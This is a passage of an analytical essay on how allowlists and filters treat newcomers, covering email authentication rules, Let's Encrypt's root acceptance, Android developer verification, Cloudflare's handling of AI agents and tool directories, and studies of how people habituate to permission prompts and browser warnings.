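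Microsoft followed in May 2025 with similar authentication rules for Outlook.com, also for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day. In November 2025 Google warned that mail that broke its rules would face temporary and permanent rejections. According to Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025), Google was enforcing its existing requirements more strictly, not changing them. Domains that weren't already bulk senders when the rules came in get less time to comply.

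The written requirements are lighter for small senders. If the repair firm sends twenty confirmations a day, it can manage with SPF or DKIM alone. But the firm is worse off if something goes wrong, because Google offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet all the requirements. Google's free monitoring service may also show no data for a domain with little traffic, to protect recipients' privacy. Google says it might not be able to analyse a request for help until the sender has more volume, so the firm might have to send more mail to find out why its mail isn't arriving.

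Complaints also hurt small senders more. Google wants every sender to keep its rate of spam reports below 0.3%. A company that sends 5,000 messages in a day can get 14 complaints and stay under that limit, but one that sends 300 exceeds it with a single complaint (though Google may not calculate a rate for so few messages). In a survey by Mailgun, which sells email services, 36.9% of senders weren't familiar with the rules.

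The amount of spam gives providers a good reason not to accept mail from every unknown sender. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, wrote that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If both figures are right, at most about 15 million such messages get through each day. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so that is roughly one bad message a day for every 170 people. Without filters, each person would get about six a day.

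There is also some evidence that authentication helps. After Google began to require some form of it in 2022, the number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received fell by 75%, according to Kumaran. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays later figures from Google, which credited the 2024 rules with a further 65% reduction, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. (Valimail sells authentication services.)

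These numbers measure compliance better than they measure safety. The count of unauthenticated messages falls when Gmail refuses a scam, but also when it refuses a parish newsletter from a badly configured server. It also falls when a sender sets up SPF, which scammers can do too. A more useful figure is the 35% drop in scams reported by users in the first month of one holiday season, compared with a year earlier. Google attributes that drop to new security features in general, so it isn't clear how much the sender rules contributed.

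### How much honest mail gets blocked?

Kumaran's announcement gives no figure for how much honest mail Gmail blocks. Google concedes that "some legitimate messages may be marked as spam", and the German provider WEB.DE admits the same about its own filters in its *FAQ*, but neither says how often it happens. If even one in every 10,000 messages that Gmail blocks were honest, Gmail would be blocking 1.5 million honest messages a day. That rate is only an illustration, and the true one could be much higher or lower.

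The rate is hard to measure because a wrongly blocked message presumably counts towards the 15 billion "unwanted" ones. If the message goes to the spam folder, the recipient can find it and correct the mistake. If the receiving server refuses a connection because of a blocklist, it never gets the message, so nobody can check afterwards whether it was honest, and even the provider that uses the blocklist can't easily tell how accurate it is.

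Some individual mistakes become public. Microsoft has posted a notice about a fault that may cause Outlook.com to reject certain IP addresses at higher rates, without saying how many. Spam Resource (2026) mentions clients whose messages bounced after they put an emoji in their display name. Google discourages this because scammers use symbols to look like verified senders, but these clients seem to have been honest businesses that wanted to stand out.

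The best-known complaint came from Carlos Fenollosa, who had run his own mail server since 1999. He started on a home connection but moved to a rented server when he found that most servers refused mail from home addresses. In *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (2022), he says he set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, joined the monitoring programmes run by Google and Microsoft, and got full marks from a testing site. He had used the same IP address for ten years without sending any spam. His messages still went missing, and in September 2022 he moved his domain to one of the large providers.

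Fenollosa doesn't say how many messages failed or which providers refused them. He says large providers delete some messages without telling anyone, but Google says it returns a code and a reason whenever it rejects one. Others had a different experience, and a reply titled *Self-Hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest* urged people to keep running their own servers.

If Fenollosa's account is accurate, though, it doesn't fit the theory very well. In Friedman and Resnick's model newcomers pay dues for a limited time, and ten years of good behaviour ought to be enough. One possible explanation is the neighbours, since Fenollosa complains that providers block whole ranges of addresses because of one spammer. Another is that he sent too little mail. If a provider needs a certain volume before it can judge a sender, somebody who writes a few letters a day may remain a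 newcomer forever. (A scheme that lets AI agents earn trust through use could have the same problem with an agent that people rarely use.)

Fenollosa's proposals were moderate. He wanted providers to stop blocking whole ranges of addresses, and to ban an address for ten minutes after a first offence, then for a day, a week and a month. He also wanted them to notify the operators of blocked servers daily and let honest ones appeal, even if they had to pay a fee. Because the bans expire, an address could recover after a spammer has moved on. The fee has the weakness that Friedman and Resnick identified, but a small fee combined with a ban for anyone who then sends spam might work well enough.

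### Did filtering push people towards Google and Microsoft?

Fenollosa called email an oligopoly, and there is good data on that part of his complaint. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate et al., 2021) identified which company receives the mail for each of several hundred thousand domains. A domain's public records name the server that accepts its mail, but that name can be misleading because a company can give Google's server a name under the company's own domain. The study therefore also checked how each server identified itself when another machine connected to it.

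Between June 2017 and June 2021, Google's share of mail service for the same 93,538 popular domains grew from 26.2% to 28.5%, and Microsoft's grew from 7.9% to 10.8%. The share of domains that ran their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. More than a quarter of the domains that stopped running their own server moved to Google or Microsoft. In a separate random sample of 580,537 .com domains, only 1,836 (about 0.3%) ran their own server in 2021. Most small sites had probably never run one, since the hosting company GoDaddy handled mail for 29% of that sample.

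Concentration increased, but it is much less clear that filtering caused it. Filtering can push people to large providers. Fenollosa switched to one because others refused the mail he sent, but a survey like this one would record only that his domain had moved, not why. The 2024 rules can't explain a trend that was under way by 2017, though earlier filtering might.

Liu and colleagues counted who receives mail, but distrust of unknown servers makes it harder to send mail. An organisation can keep its own server for incoming mail and pay another company to send its outgoing mail, which is roughly what T-Online told private users to do. The survey would still count that organisation as running its own server, even though filtering had forced it to hire another company, so the figures could understate the effect.

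They overstate the decline in another respect. Some domains route incoming mail through a security company such as Proofpoint or Mimecast, which removes spam and passes the rest to the customer's own server. Both companies grew over the four years. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite the earlier survey's finding that 13% of the top 1,000 domains used one of two such services. A domain that hires one no longer counts as self-hosted, even if its old server still runs behind the filter. Those customers were trying to avoid other people's spam, which is a different problem from having their own mail refused.

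Other patterns suggest ordinary commercial reasons. GoDaddy's share of mail in the .com sample also fell, even though it is an established company (its customers may have shared addresses with spammers). In Brazil, 65% of the popular domains used Google or Microsoft, compared with 39.3% overall, while in Russia and China local companies had large shares. If distrust of small servers were the main cause, the results would be unlikely to differ so much between countries. Price, convenience and the other software that comes with a Google or Microsoft account probably matter more. Filtering probably added to the trend, but these figures don't show by how much.

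To find out, researchers would need to ask organisations why they moved, or compare servers that had delivery problems with similar ones that didn't. They would also need to include new organisations. Liu and colleagues followed only domains that existed throughout the four years. That is sensible for tracking changes, but it leaves out every newcomer, including any firm that started in 2019 and chose Google on its first day because somebody had warned it about spam filters.

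## Who is kept out by today's lists of apps, certificates and AI agents?

Mail providers mostly judge an unknown sender by clues such as its sending history. Browsers, phones and many websites instead use a list of approved entries, and whoever keeps the list usually publishes the conditions for joining it, so it is possible to find out what a newcomer has to do, how long it takes, who decides, and what a refused applicant can try next. Joining can take from ten minutes on a web form to several years of audits and waiting.

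### Browser certificates

A secure website sends the browser a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. The organisation that signs it, called a certificate authority, first checks that the applicant controls the name. A browser can't check millions of sites individually, so it carries a list of the authorities' master certificates, known as roots. If a site's certificate doesn't lead back to one of these roots, the visitor gets an error page.

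This default-deny rule is strict for a good reason. Mozilla's *CA/Application Process* warns applicants that, once they are on the list, the world will normally trust them to identify any website. A careless or dishonest authority could therefore help an attacker impersonate even a bank that has never dealt with that authority.

Let's Encrypt, now one of the best-known certificate authorities, was once a newcomer to this list. The Internet Security Research Group, a Californian non-profit, set it up to issue free certificates automatically and generated its root in June 2015, when no browser included it. Josh Aas, the group's executive director, estimated that it takes three to six years to get a new root accepted and onto most people's devices (Aas (2016), *Let's Encrypt Root to be Trusted by Mozilla*, which announced the root's first acceptance).

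Let's Encrypt avoided most of the wait with a cross-signature. An authority already on the list signs the newcomer's certificate, so browsers can trace everything the newcomer issues back to a root they accept. IdenTrust, whose root Windows, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems had long carried, signed for Let's Encrypt in October 2015. All the major browsers then accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates, as Aas (2015) announced in *Let's Encrypt is Trusted*.

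Meanwhile, Let's Encrypt applied to join each list in its own right. Mozilla's public file on the application, *Add ISRG / Let's Encrypt root certificate*, shows that Let's Encrypt supplied a readiness assessment by outside auditors and then full audits covering September to December 2015. It then waited in a queue for a public discussion in which anybody could object.

When Mozilla discussed whether to accept Let's Encrypt's root certificate, one commenter pointed out that criminals had used a Let's Encrypt certificate on a site that spread banking malware, and that Let's Encrypt had reportedly declined to revoke it. Gervase Markham replied for Mozilla that it doesn't require certificate authorities to police website content. Another commenter wanted Mozilla to refuse the root and leave Let's Encrypt dependent on a cross-signature, as a way of keeping some control over it. Mozilla kept the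 discussion open while Let's Encrypt dealt with the questions, then approved the root in time for Firefox 50, due in late 2016.

In late July 2018, Microsoft became the last major company to add Let's Encrypt's root certificate to its list of trusted roots, a little over three years after it was generated. By then Let's Encrypt was providing certificates for more than 115 million websites (Let's Encrypt, 2018). If IdenTrust, an authority already on those lists, had refused to sign Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificates, those sites would have had to use another authority or go without certificates.

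Even then, many devices still had old copies of the list. An Android phone gets its list through operating system updates, and both the manufacturer and the mobile carrier have to adapt each update before the owner can install it. Manufacturers often don't do this. In September 2020, 33.8% of Android devices ran versions too old to include the Let's Encrypt root, according to *Standing on Our Own Two Feet* (Hoffman-Andrews, 2020). These devices made up only about 1–5% of traffic to the large sites Let's Encrypt consulted. But Hoffman-Andrews worried that many of their owners couldn't afford a new phone every four years, and those were the people Let's Encrypt most wanted to help.

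The old phones still accepted certificates that led back to IdenTrust's root, but that root was due to expire in September 2021. Let's Encrypt postponed the switch to its own root twice during 2020, the second time because of Android, according to updates to Aas (2019), *Transitioning to ISRG's Root*. Hoffman-Andrews thought a further cross-signature was unlikely, because an authority that signs for another becomes responsible for everything the other does.

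About six weeks later, IdenTrust agreed to sign for another three years. *Extending Android Device Compatibility for Let's Encrypt Certificates* (Aas and Gable, 2020) explained that this could work even though IdenTrust's root was about to expire, because Android is designed to ignore the expiry dates of the roots on its list. The last cross-signature ran out on 30 September 2024, nearly nine years after the first. By the time Let's Encrypt (2023) announced that it wouldn't seek another, 93.9% of Android devices had its own root.

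Mozilla says that adding a new certificate authority to its list typically takes up to two years, although its *CA/Root Inclusion Overview* gives four to eight months for an applicant whose paperwork is complete and correct from the start. The applicant has to justify in writing why Mozilla's users need its root, and Mozilla treats the lack of a past record as adding to the risk. It suggests that some applicants would do better to work under an authority that is already listed. Rejected applicants may apply again.

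Google promises less for its Chrome browser. The Chrome Root Program's *Apply for Inclusion* does not guarantee a processing time, and under its terms Google "is not obligated to justify any inclusion decision".

Established authorities have an easier time. Mozilla gives priority to requests that replace a root already on its list. When Let's Encrypt generated two new roots in September 2025, it signed them with its old ones so that it could prepare to issue certificates under them before any browser had accepted them (Gable, 2025, *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates*). Favoring established authorities is reasonable, since ten years of issuing certificates is better evidence than an application form. But Let's Encrypt could build that record only because IdenTrust took a risk on it.

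Slowness is probably easier to justify for the list of trusted certificate authorities than for the other lists considered here, because a single bad entry can endanger every website. Let's Encrypt also avoided the worst effects of the wait through a cross-signature from an already trusted authority. But its success doesn't show how many would-be authorities gave up because nobody would sign for them.

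### Android developer verification

Android phones allow sideloading, which means installing apps from outside Google Play, Google's app store. Google's new rule requires developers to verify their identity and register their apps, wherever they distribute them. Unregistered apps can't be installed the normal way on certified Android devices, which include most phones sold with Google's services.

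The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. For now it covers seven stores, including Google Play and the stores of Xiaomi, Oppo and Samsung, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). The original timeline was broader and would have applied the September requirement to any app installed on a certified device in those countries (Android Developers Blog, 2025).

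In January 2027 Google will extend the rule worldwide. Google will start with the same seven stores and expand over several months to every source of apps, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. The rule will then cover programs that hobbyists offer on their own websites. Google makes the decision even when the app comes from another company's store.

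Most professional developers will find registration easy. Google says on the Android Developers Blog (2026) that registering an app takes less than ten minutes and that a developer who has already verified their identity through Google Play is "likely already set". Developers who have not dealt with Google before have more to do. According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, they must pay a fee, show government identification, accept Google's terms, provide evidence that they hold their app's private signing key, and list the names that identify their apps.

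In August Google added limited accounts that let students and hobbyists share their apps with up to 50 authorised devices without paying a registration fee or showing government ID. (Google had first set the limit at 20.) Fifty devices is plenty for a school project, but a volunteer who writes an app for a large choir might need a full account.

If a developer doesn't register, users can still install the app through Google's "advanced flow". They turn on an option in the phone's developer settings, confirm their identity, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. After that, they can allow apps from unverified developers for seven days or indefinitely. People who install apps with ADB, a developer tool usually run from a connected computer, don't have to wait.

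Google imposes the delay because some scammers pressure their victims into installing a malicious app immediately. A day's wait gives the victim time to hang up and ask somebody. It also discourages people from trying legitimate unregistered apps, since many won't come back the next day to finish installing something they were only curious about. Someone who chooses "indefinitely" has to wait only once, so the delay mainly affects whichever unregistered app a person wants first.

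#### What "over 99% of installs" leaves out

Pogorelec reports Google's claim that registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. If so, the new barrier will affect few installs. But the figure is a poor measure of how many developers the rule affects, because a small number of popular apps can account for nearly all installs.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 developers have one app each. Ten of the apps have a million installs each, and the other 990 have a hundred each. If only the ten popular developers register, their apps account for 10 million of about 10.1 million installs, or 99%, even though 99% of the developers haven't registered. The real situation must be less extreme, since developers have registered millions of apps, but we can't tell from the install figure how much less.

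A worldwide total can also hide a difference between Google Play and everywhere else. In June, Google's Matthew Forsythe said that registered apps covered "nearly all installs on Google Play" but only "a large majority" of those from outside it (Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*). Suppose that 95% of installs came from Google Play, all of them of registered apps. If a fifth of the installs from outside Google Play were of unregistered apps, registered apps would still make up 99% of the total.

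Google's percentage is a share of installs, so it also leaves out apps that were never written, such as one a student gives up on after reading the requirements. It would be better to count the active developers outside Google Play who haven't registered, record their reasons, and compare the number of new developers before and after the rule.

#### The objections

F-Droid, a catalogue of thousands of free and open-source apps, has called the requirement an "existential" threat, according to Keep Android Open. Many such apps come from volunteers, some of whom may not want to identify themselves to Google. Others may have lost interest years ago in apps that still work, so there may be nobody to register them. Google has published a guide to registering apps in open-source catalogues, but somebody must still be willing to follow it.

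Keep Android Open argues that an identity check doesn't make code any safer, because malware authors can register too, while independent developers and dissidents often can't. Google concedes part of this, since it intends verification to confirm who a developer is, not to review an app's contents, according to Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer*. An identity check can still help once an app turns out to be malicious, because a banned developer will find it harder to come back under another name (the reasoning behind Friedman and Resnick's single identifier). After two months, it is too early to tell how much malware verification will prevent.

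Google has a weaker answer for people who need to stay anonymous. An activist under an authoritarian government may have good reason not to give a large company proof that they wrote a privacy tool. The limited account avoids the ID check, but a tool for protesters isn't much use if it can reach only 50 phones. The advanced flow has no such limit, but every user has to go through the waiting period.

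The campaign exaggerates in places. It claims on its website that the rule has no opt-out and that the advanced flow exists only as a blog post and mock-ups, but Google has since started to release the flow. The campaign has a stronger complaint that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without a new version of Android. Google could therefore make the process harder or remove it later.

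In a poll by the news site Android Authority earlier this year, 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it makes Android less open. Poll respondents on a site for Android enthusiasts are not typical phone owners, but they probably include many of the people who sideload apps.

### Websites that admit agents

Cloudflare's decisions about agents matter because roughly a fifth of all websites use its network. In August 2025 it introduced a category called signed agents, which Lee describes in *The age of agents*. The category covers agents directed by many different users, rather than bots that each do one job for their own company.

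To qualify, the service that runs the agent has to follow Cloudflare's policy and sign its web requests using a method called Web Bot Auth. The service signs parts of each request with a private key, and Cloudflare checks the signature with the matching public key, which the service publishes. An impostor without the private key can't pass this check by copying the agent's name.

The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose from the company Block, and the remote browsers of Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also put its own remote browser, Browser Rendering, in the new category. It was therefore deciding whether to admit products similar to one it sells.

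Signing requests is also one of three ways an operator can establish its identity for Verified status. It can instead publish a list of its IP addresses and use a stable name for its software, or let Cloudflare confirm the addresses through DNS. The bot must send requests at a reasonable rate and obey the instructions websites publish for bots. Cloudflare can remove a service that leaves security holes unpatched or whose traffic doesn't match its stated purpose.

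An honest operator with some technical skill could meet all those conditions, but Cloudflare apparently also required a minimum volume of traffic. Nemethi (2025) described this requirement in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, and wrote that Cloudflare delisted inactive bots until their traffic returned. In *Cloudflare Verified Bot status*, the website-monitoring company Uptime.com gives the minimum as 1,000 requests a day across several domains.

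A new agent needs users to reach the 1,000 requests a day that Cloudflare had required for Verified status, but people won't keep using an agent that websites turn away. Small email senders have a similar problem. Cloudflare now describes Verified status in terms of honest identification and good behaviour and doesn't mention volume, so the minimum may no longer apply.

Uptime.com's software visits customers' websites at regular intervals to check that they are working. The company also says that if the software lacks Verified status, Cloudflare's standard rules may block these visits or set a test that the software can't pass. The customer then gets a false alert that the website is down. Customers notice these false blocks because they are paying for the visits, but a shop gets no such alert when an agent fails to open its page.

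#### From a silent queue to automatic checks

Until August 2026, a Cloudflare employee judged every bot application against internal criteria. Applicants couldn't see whether anyone had looked at their form, and had to email the support team to ask. In *BotBase for Operators*, Laxman writes that the operators Cloudflare spoke to compared the process to a black box. The number of new bots submitted each year had also grown about sevenfold since 2023 and had become too large to review manually.

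Under the new system, a program checks whether the bot duplicates one already in the directory and whether its name is specific enough to distinguish it from the others. Most importantly, the program tests the proof of identity, for example by fetching the list of addresses or checking the signature. If the bot passes these checks, it can go into the directory immediately. Otherwise, the application goes to an employee with the problem marked.

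Applicants can now see whether Cloudflare has accepted their bot, rejected it or not yet reviewed it. A rejection comes with a reason and steps for fixing the problem, and the applicant can then resubmit the form. This is a real improvement for newcomers, who can now correct errors such as a mistake in a list of addresses. Cloudflare says most applications will move faster, but its announcement included no target or typical waiting time, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

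Like email authentication, these checks verify an operator's identity but not its honesty. PPC Land adds that they have no effect on bots whose operators never apply (in 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its crawler).

Websites can also block agents that are in Cloudflare's directory. The operator of a blocked agent can't appeal within the system, so it would have to contact the website directly. Cloudflare eventually wants to give operators a way to ask websites to let them in if they can show that their bot is useful, but it has set no date for this.

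#### The default since September

In July 2026 Cloudflare divided AI bots into three groups that a website can treat separately. Search bots build search indexes, Training bots collect material for training models, and Agent bots visit pages on behalf of a user. A Verified bot used to get through automatically, but now its group determines whether a site lets it in, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*.

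Since 15 September, Cloudflare's default settings for newly joined websites have blocked Training and Agent bots, but not Search bots, on pages with advertisements. The reasoning is that these pages are meant for human visitors. That makes sense for a newspaper, which earns nothing when an agent reads an article and ignores the adverts.

Blocking agents by default makes less sense for a business that wants bookings. Suppose the printer repair firm put its website behind Cloudflare in October and carried a few adverts from parts suppliers on its booking page. Unless the owner changed the setting, the site would block an agent trying to book a repair, even one run by OpenAI with Verified status. The owner would probably want the customer but might not know the setting exists. Here the newcomer is the website, which loses business because of its own default-deny rule.

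Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, had already objected to an earlier default, which blocked AI crawlers unless they paid. They acknowledge that some abusive crawlers ignore a site's instructions and drive up its bandwidth costs, but they object that Cloudflare's choices become policy for a large part of the web without public oversight. They give the hypothetical example of a new crawler that competes with one of Cloudflare's partners and ends up on the blocklist. They were writing about crawlers, but a new agent could face the same problem.

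Nemethi makes a similar argument about agents. He supports cryptographic signatures, but says new and niche agents start at a disadvantage if the signal websites trust depends on one company's directory and rules. He would prefer a directory that doesn't depend on any single verifier.

Cloudflare's position, in Laxman's words, is that it is "ultimately up to the individual site owner" which traffic to allow, although he was making a general point and not answering these critics by name. Owners can change the setting, including those on Cloudflare's free plan.

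There is some evidence that few owners would change the setting, though. In June 2024, before Cloudflare offered its one-click block, AI bots visited about 39% of the million most popular sites on its network, and only 2.98% blocked or challenged them, according to Cloudflare figures reported by PPC Land. Most owners may not have minded the bots, or may not have thought about them. Either way, when so few people make an active choice, the company that sets the default has a lot of influence over which agents get in. An owner's right to change the setting is therefore a good answer to the charge that Cloudflare forces websites to block agents, but a weaker one to the charge that it is a gatekeeper.

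### Tool directories and company registries

An agent that can reach the web still has to find the tool it needs. Entry conditions vary much more among directories of tools than among certificates. ClawHub requires a week-old account, while OpenAI reviews each app. The repair firm's booking server could probably pass Anthropic's automatic scan. Anthropic's "Verified" label would be harder to get, because it goes to some of the most useful servers, and a server with no users may have trouble showing that it is useful.

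A company's private registry is harder for a newcomer to enter, because somebody inside the company has to ask for the server. Even if the administrator approved the repair firm's server, the approval would apply only at that company, and the firm would have to start again with its next customer. Gaining acceptance was much easier for Let's Encrypt, because a single cross-signature from IdenTrust made its certificates work in every major browser.

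If forty offices near the repair firm each keep their own registry, the firm needs forty approvals. Each administrator may reasonably decide that one printer repair isn't worth an hour spent checking the firm's server, so the firm could lose all forty customers even if no one distrusts it. A large supplier also needs forty approvals, but more employees will ask for its server, and each hour of checking can serve many more bookings.

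New software also tends to change often. Where an administrator approves a fixed version, as with ChatGPT's frozen tool lists, a young firm still fixing its booking tool may need approval again every few weeks, while an established competitor with a settled product would rarely need it. The malicious update to postmark-mcp showed why version checks are worth having, but they burden newcomers most.

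A comparison of these directories with Mozilla's or Cloudflare's lists should include how many developers apply, how many the list-keeper refuses and why, and how long decisions take, with first-time applicants counted separately. The number of applications alone is not enough, because Cloudflare's sevenfold growth would look the same whether it refused 1% of bots or half of them.

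## Did people read permission requests and browser warnings?

A permission request protects people only if they read it, understand it, and refuse it when it is harmful. Phones and browsers showed such requests long before AI agents did, and researchers have recorded how people responded, in some cases to millions of warnings.

### Android's install screen

In 2011 Google didn't review the apps in the Android Market, its app store. Instead, when a user pressed "Download", Android listed what the app would be able to use, such as the camera or the phone's contacts. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

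In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) examined whether this helped people. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements and observed 25 others in a coffee shop. To avoid hinting at the subject, they introduced themselves only as computer science students and asked each person to install a coupon app on their own phone. After the person passed the permissions screen, a researcher asked what had been on it.

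Of the 24 people whose results counted, four had looked at the permissions. Ten knew that the screen listed them but hadn't looked this time, and the other ten had never noticed them. With so few people, the true share who look could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. But 17.5% of survey respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app, so two quite different methods produced nearly the same result.

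Three of the ten who knew about the permissions said they used to read them. "I used to look...I just stopped doing that," one of them said. A woman who had worried about apps that requested her location gradually stopped worrying because so many of them did. About 90% of apps showed at least one permission, so users could learn almost nothing from a list of permissions about whether an app was unusual.

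Reading the list was little help to people who didn't understand it. Each person in the survey answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight out of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. Android's headings caused some of the mistakes. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of those asked thought it let the app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who thought it let the app place calls.

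In the coffee shop, the researchers also asked people whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine of the 25 were right, which is no better than guessing. One who got it wrong had some experience developing Android apps. To be sure that an app couldn't send messages, a person had to know that Android had a separate permission for it, one of 134.

The install screen did have some effect. Five of the 25 could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions, although two of those five had understood the permissions very poorly. In the survey, 57% claimed to have cancelled an installation for this reason, but people tend to exaggerate how careful they are. Only two of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had acted on them.

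Felt and colleagues suggested that a careful minority might be enough, because its members could warn everyone else in reviews. Nearly all the people in the coffee shop read reviews before they chose an app. This could work well for an app with thousands of users, but it wouldn't help with a new app that nobody has reviewed, or with a request that only one person will ever see, such as an AI agent's request to run a particular command.

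### Asking at the moment of use

Android's designers put permissions on the install screen because they feared that people would start saying "OK" to everything if the phone interrupted them too often. Most people dismissed the screen anyway, and it gave them little information to help them decide. Users could see that an app requested their location, but not when or why the app would use it.

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) modified Android to record how often, and under what circumstances, installed apps used protected data. In exit interviews, at least 80% of the 36 participants said they would have wanted to block at least one request. They cared what their apps did, even though they had accepted the permissions at installation.

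Asking people for permission every time would have been impossible, though. *Android Permissions Remystified* draws on 27 million data points, or 750,000 per person. Not all of these would have needed a decision, but nobody could answer even a small fraction of that many questions. Wijesekera and colleagues write that people who are asked too often, and in harmless situations, may stop paying attention. But if the phone rarely asks, apps will do things that the owner would have refused.

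Later in 2015, Google released a version of Android in which apps have to request the more sensitive permissions while running. Users can now refuse one permission and keep the app, and they often have a better idea of the reason for the request. If someone taps a microphone button and the app then requests the microphone, the reason is fairly obvious. But users still have to notice when a request doesn't fit what they are doing.

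### Why attention falls

Most permission requests are harmless, so someone who approves all of them without reading is nearly always right. A rough calculation shows when reading is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, d the chance that a reader would recognize the harm, L the loss if the request goes through, and c the cost of reading it. Reading pays only if

p × d × L > c

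Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reader would catch half of the harmful ones, and reading each request takes ten seconds. Reading is then worthwhile only if the loss from a harmful request is worth more than 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, of the user's time. A stolen bank password would easily exceed that, but an unwanted advertisement wouldn't. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that designers can make reading less worthwhile by adding harmless requests, which lowers p, or by using confusing wording, which lowers d.

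Users don't do this calculation. Much of the decline in their attention comes from habituation, an automatic process in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. The brain compares a new message with its memory of earlier ones and, if they look alike, pays less attention to the new one. This is a particular problem for permission requests because a harmful request usually appears in the same box as the harmless ones, with the same buttons. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw a message many times in quick succession before its contents changed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 14% noticed the change immediately.

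The habit can also spread to messages that look familiar. For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed a consent request in 12 versions to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more it looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording made people less likely to consent, and so did buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, although findings in social psychology had suggested the opposite. Their explanation is that people have had to accept so many licence agreements that they now accept anything similar without thinking. The result is more worrying because users of a privacy tool presumably care more than most people about what they agree to.

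#### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues wanted to see habituation develop over several days, since most earlier experiments had lasted a single session. They scanned each of 15 people's brains at the same time every day for five days and tracked their eye movements. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software.

People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Activity in parts of the brain that process images also fell as people saw the same warnings again. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The researchers varied the appearance of half of the warnings by adding a symbol, a red background or movement, and attention to these fell more slowly.

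This experiment shows that habituation happens but reveals little about its consequences. Hardly anyone sees 160 security warnings in a day, and the people in the scanner had nothing to lose by ignoring them. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment to see what people would do on their own phones.

#### Three weeks with an app store

In the second experiment, 102 students used a small app store for three weeks. Each weekday they chose three apps from a new category, installed them and ranked them. The researchers had built the store, but they told the students they had no connection to it and couldn't vouch for its apps.

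The students were not to install any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a short quiz on this rule before they started. They then saw a realistic number of permission screens, on average fewer than five a day.

At the start, the students refused 87% of the apps that broke the rule. After three weeks, those who had always seen the same design refused 55%, while those whose screen changed its appearance each time refused 76%.

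At least some of this drop was probably habituation. Part of it may also have come from students who broke the rule on the second day, came to no harm, and decided that the apps were safe. But both groups had the same opportunity to learn this, so it doesn't explain why the changing screens worked better.

The experiment may also have made the task too easy. More than a third of the permission screens contained one of the four forbidden items, so the students had frequent reminders of what they were looking for. Someone who meets one harmful request in a thousand gets much less practice and would probably miss a larger share of them. On the other hand, the students were ranking apps for course credit, and people protecting their own bank accounts might take more care.

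### Warnings that people heeded

Before 2013, most laboratory studies found that people ignored browser warnings. In one from 2006, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a warning about a website's certificate without reading it. But people may behave differently in a laboratory. In a later study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

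In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million warnings in their own browsers, using data the users had agreed to share. The data came from the spring and early summer of 2013. For each type of warning, they calculated the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
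|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back from most malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and Chrome. For malware, they turned back from about 93% of warnings in Firefox and 77% in Chrome. Both browsers based the warnings on Google's Safe Browsing list, which has so few false entries that Akhawe and Felt treated nearly every warning as correct. The percentages are therefore close to a true catch rate (the share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses), and they are far higher than one would expect from the install-screen study.

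Certificate errors are different because many of them are false alarms. Browsers show them for expired certificates and mismatched names as well as for unlisted authorities. An error may mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but the cause is often a badly configured server. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning. Someone who clicked through may have been careless or may have known the site was safe, so a 70% click-through rate doesn't mean people missed 70% of attacks.

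Safe Browsing warnings come from a blocklist, so they mean that somebody has found a problem with the site. The most common certificate error comes from an allowlist and means only that no authority on the browser's list has vouched for the site. People heeded the Safe Browsing warnings much more, with good reason. When a default-deny system asks the user about everything it doesn't recognize, most of what it asks about will be harmless, and people will learn to assume so.

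Chrome's figures for different certificate errors fit this explanation. Certificates from an unlisted authority caused 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through 82% of them. Expired certificates caused about 18% of warnings, and users clicked through 57%. People also dismissed the more common error faster. About half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. They also say that expired certificates may instead surprise people because the site used to work, while a site with an unlisted authority gives the warning on every visit.

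#### Why Chrome did worse than Firefox

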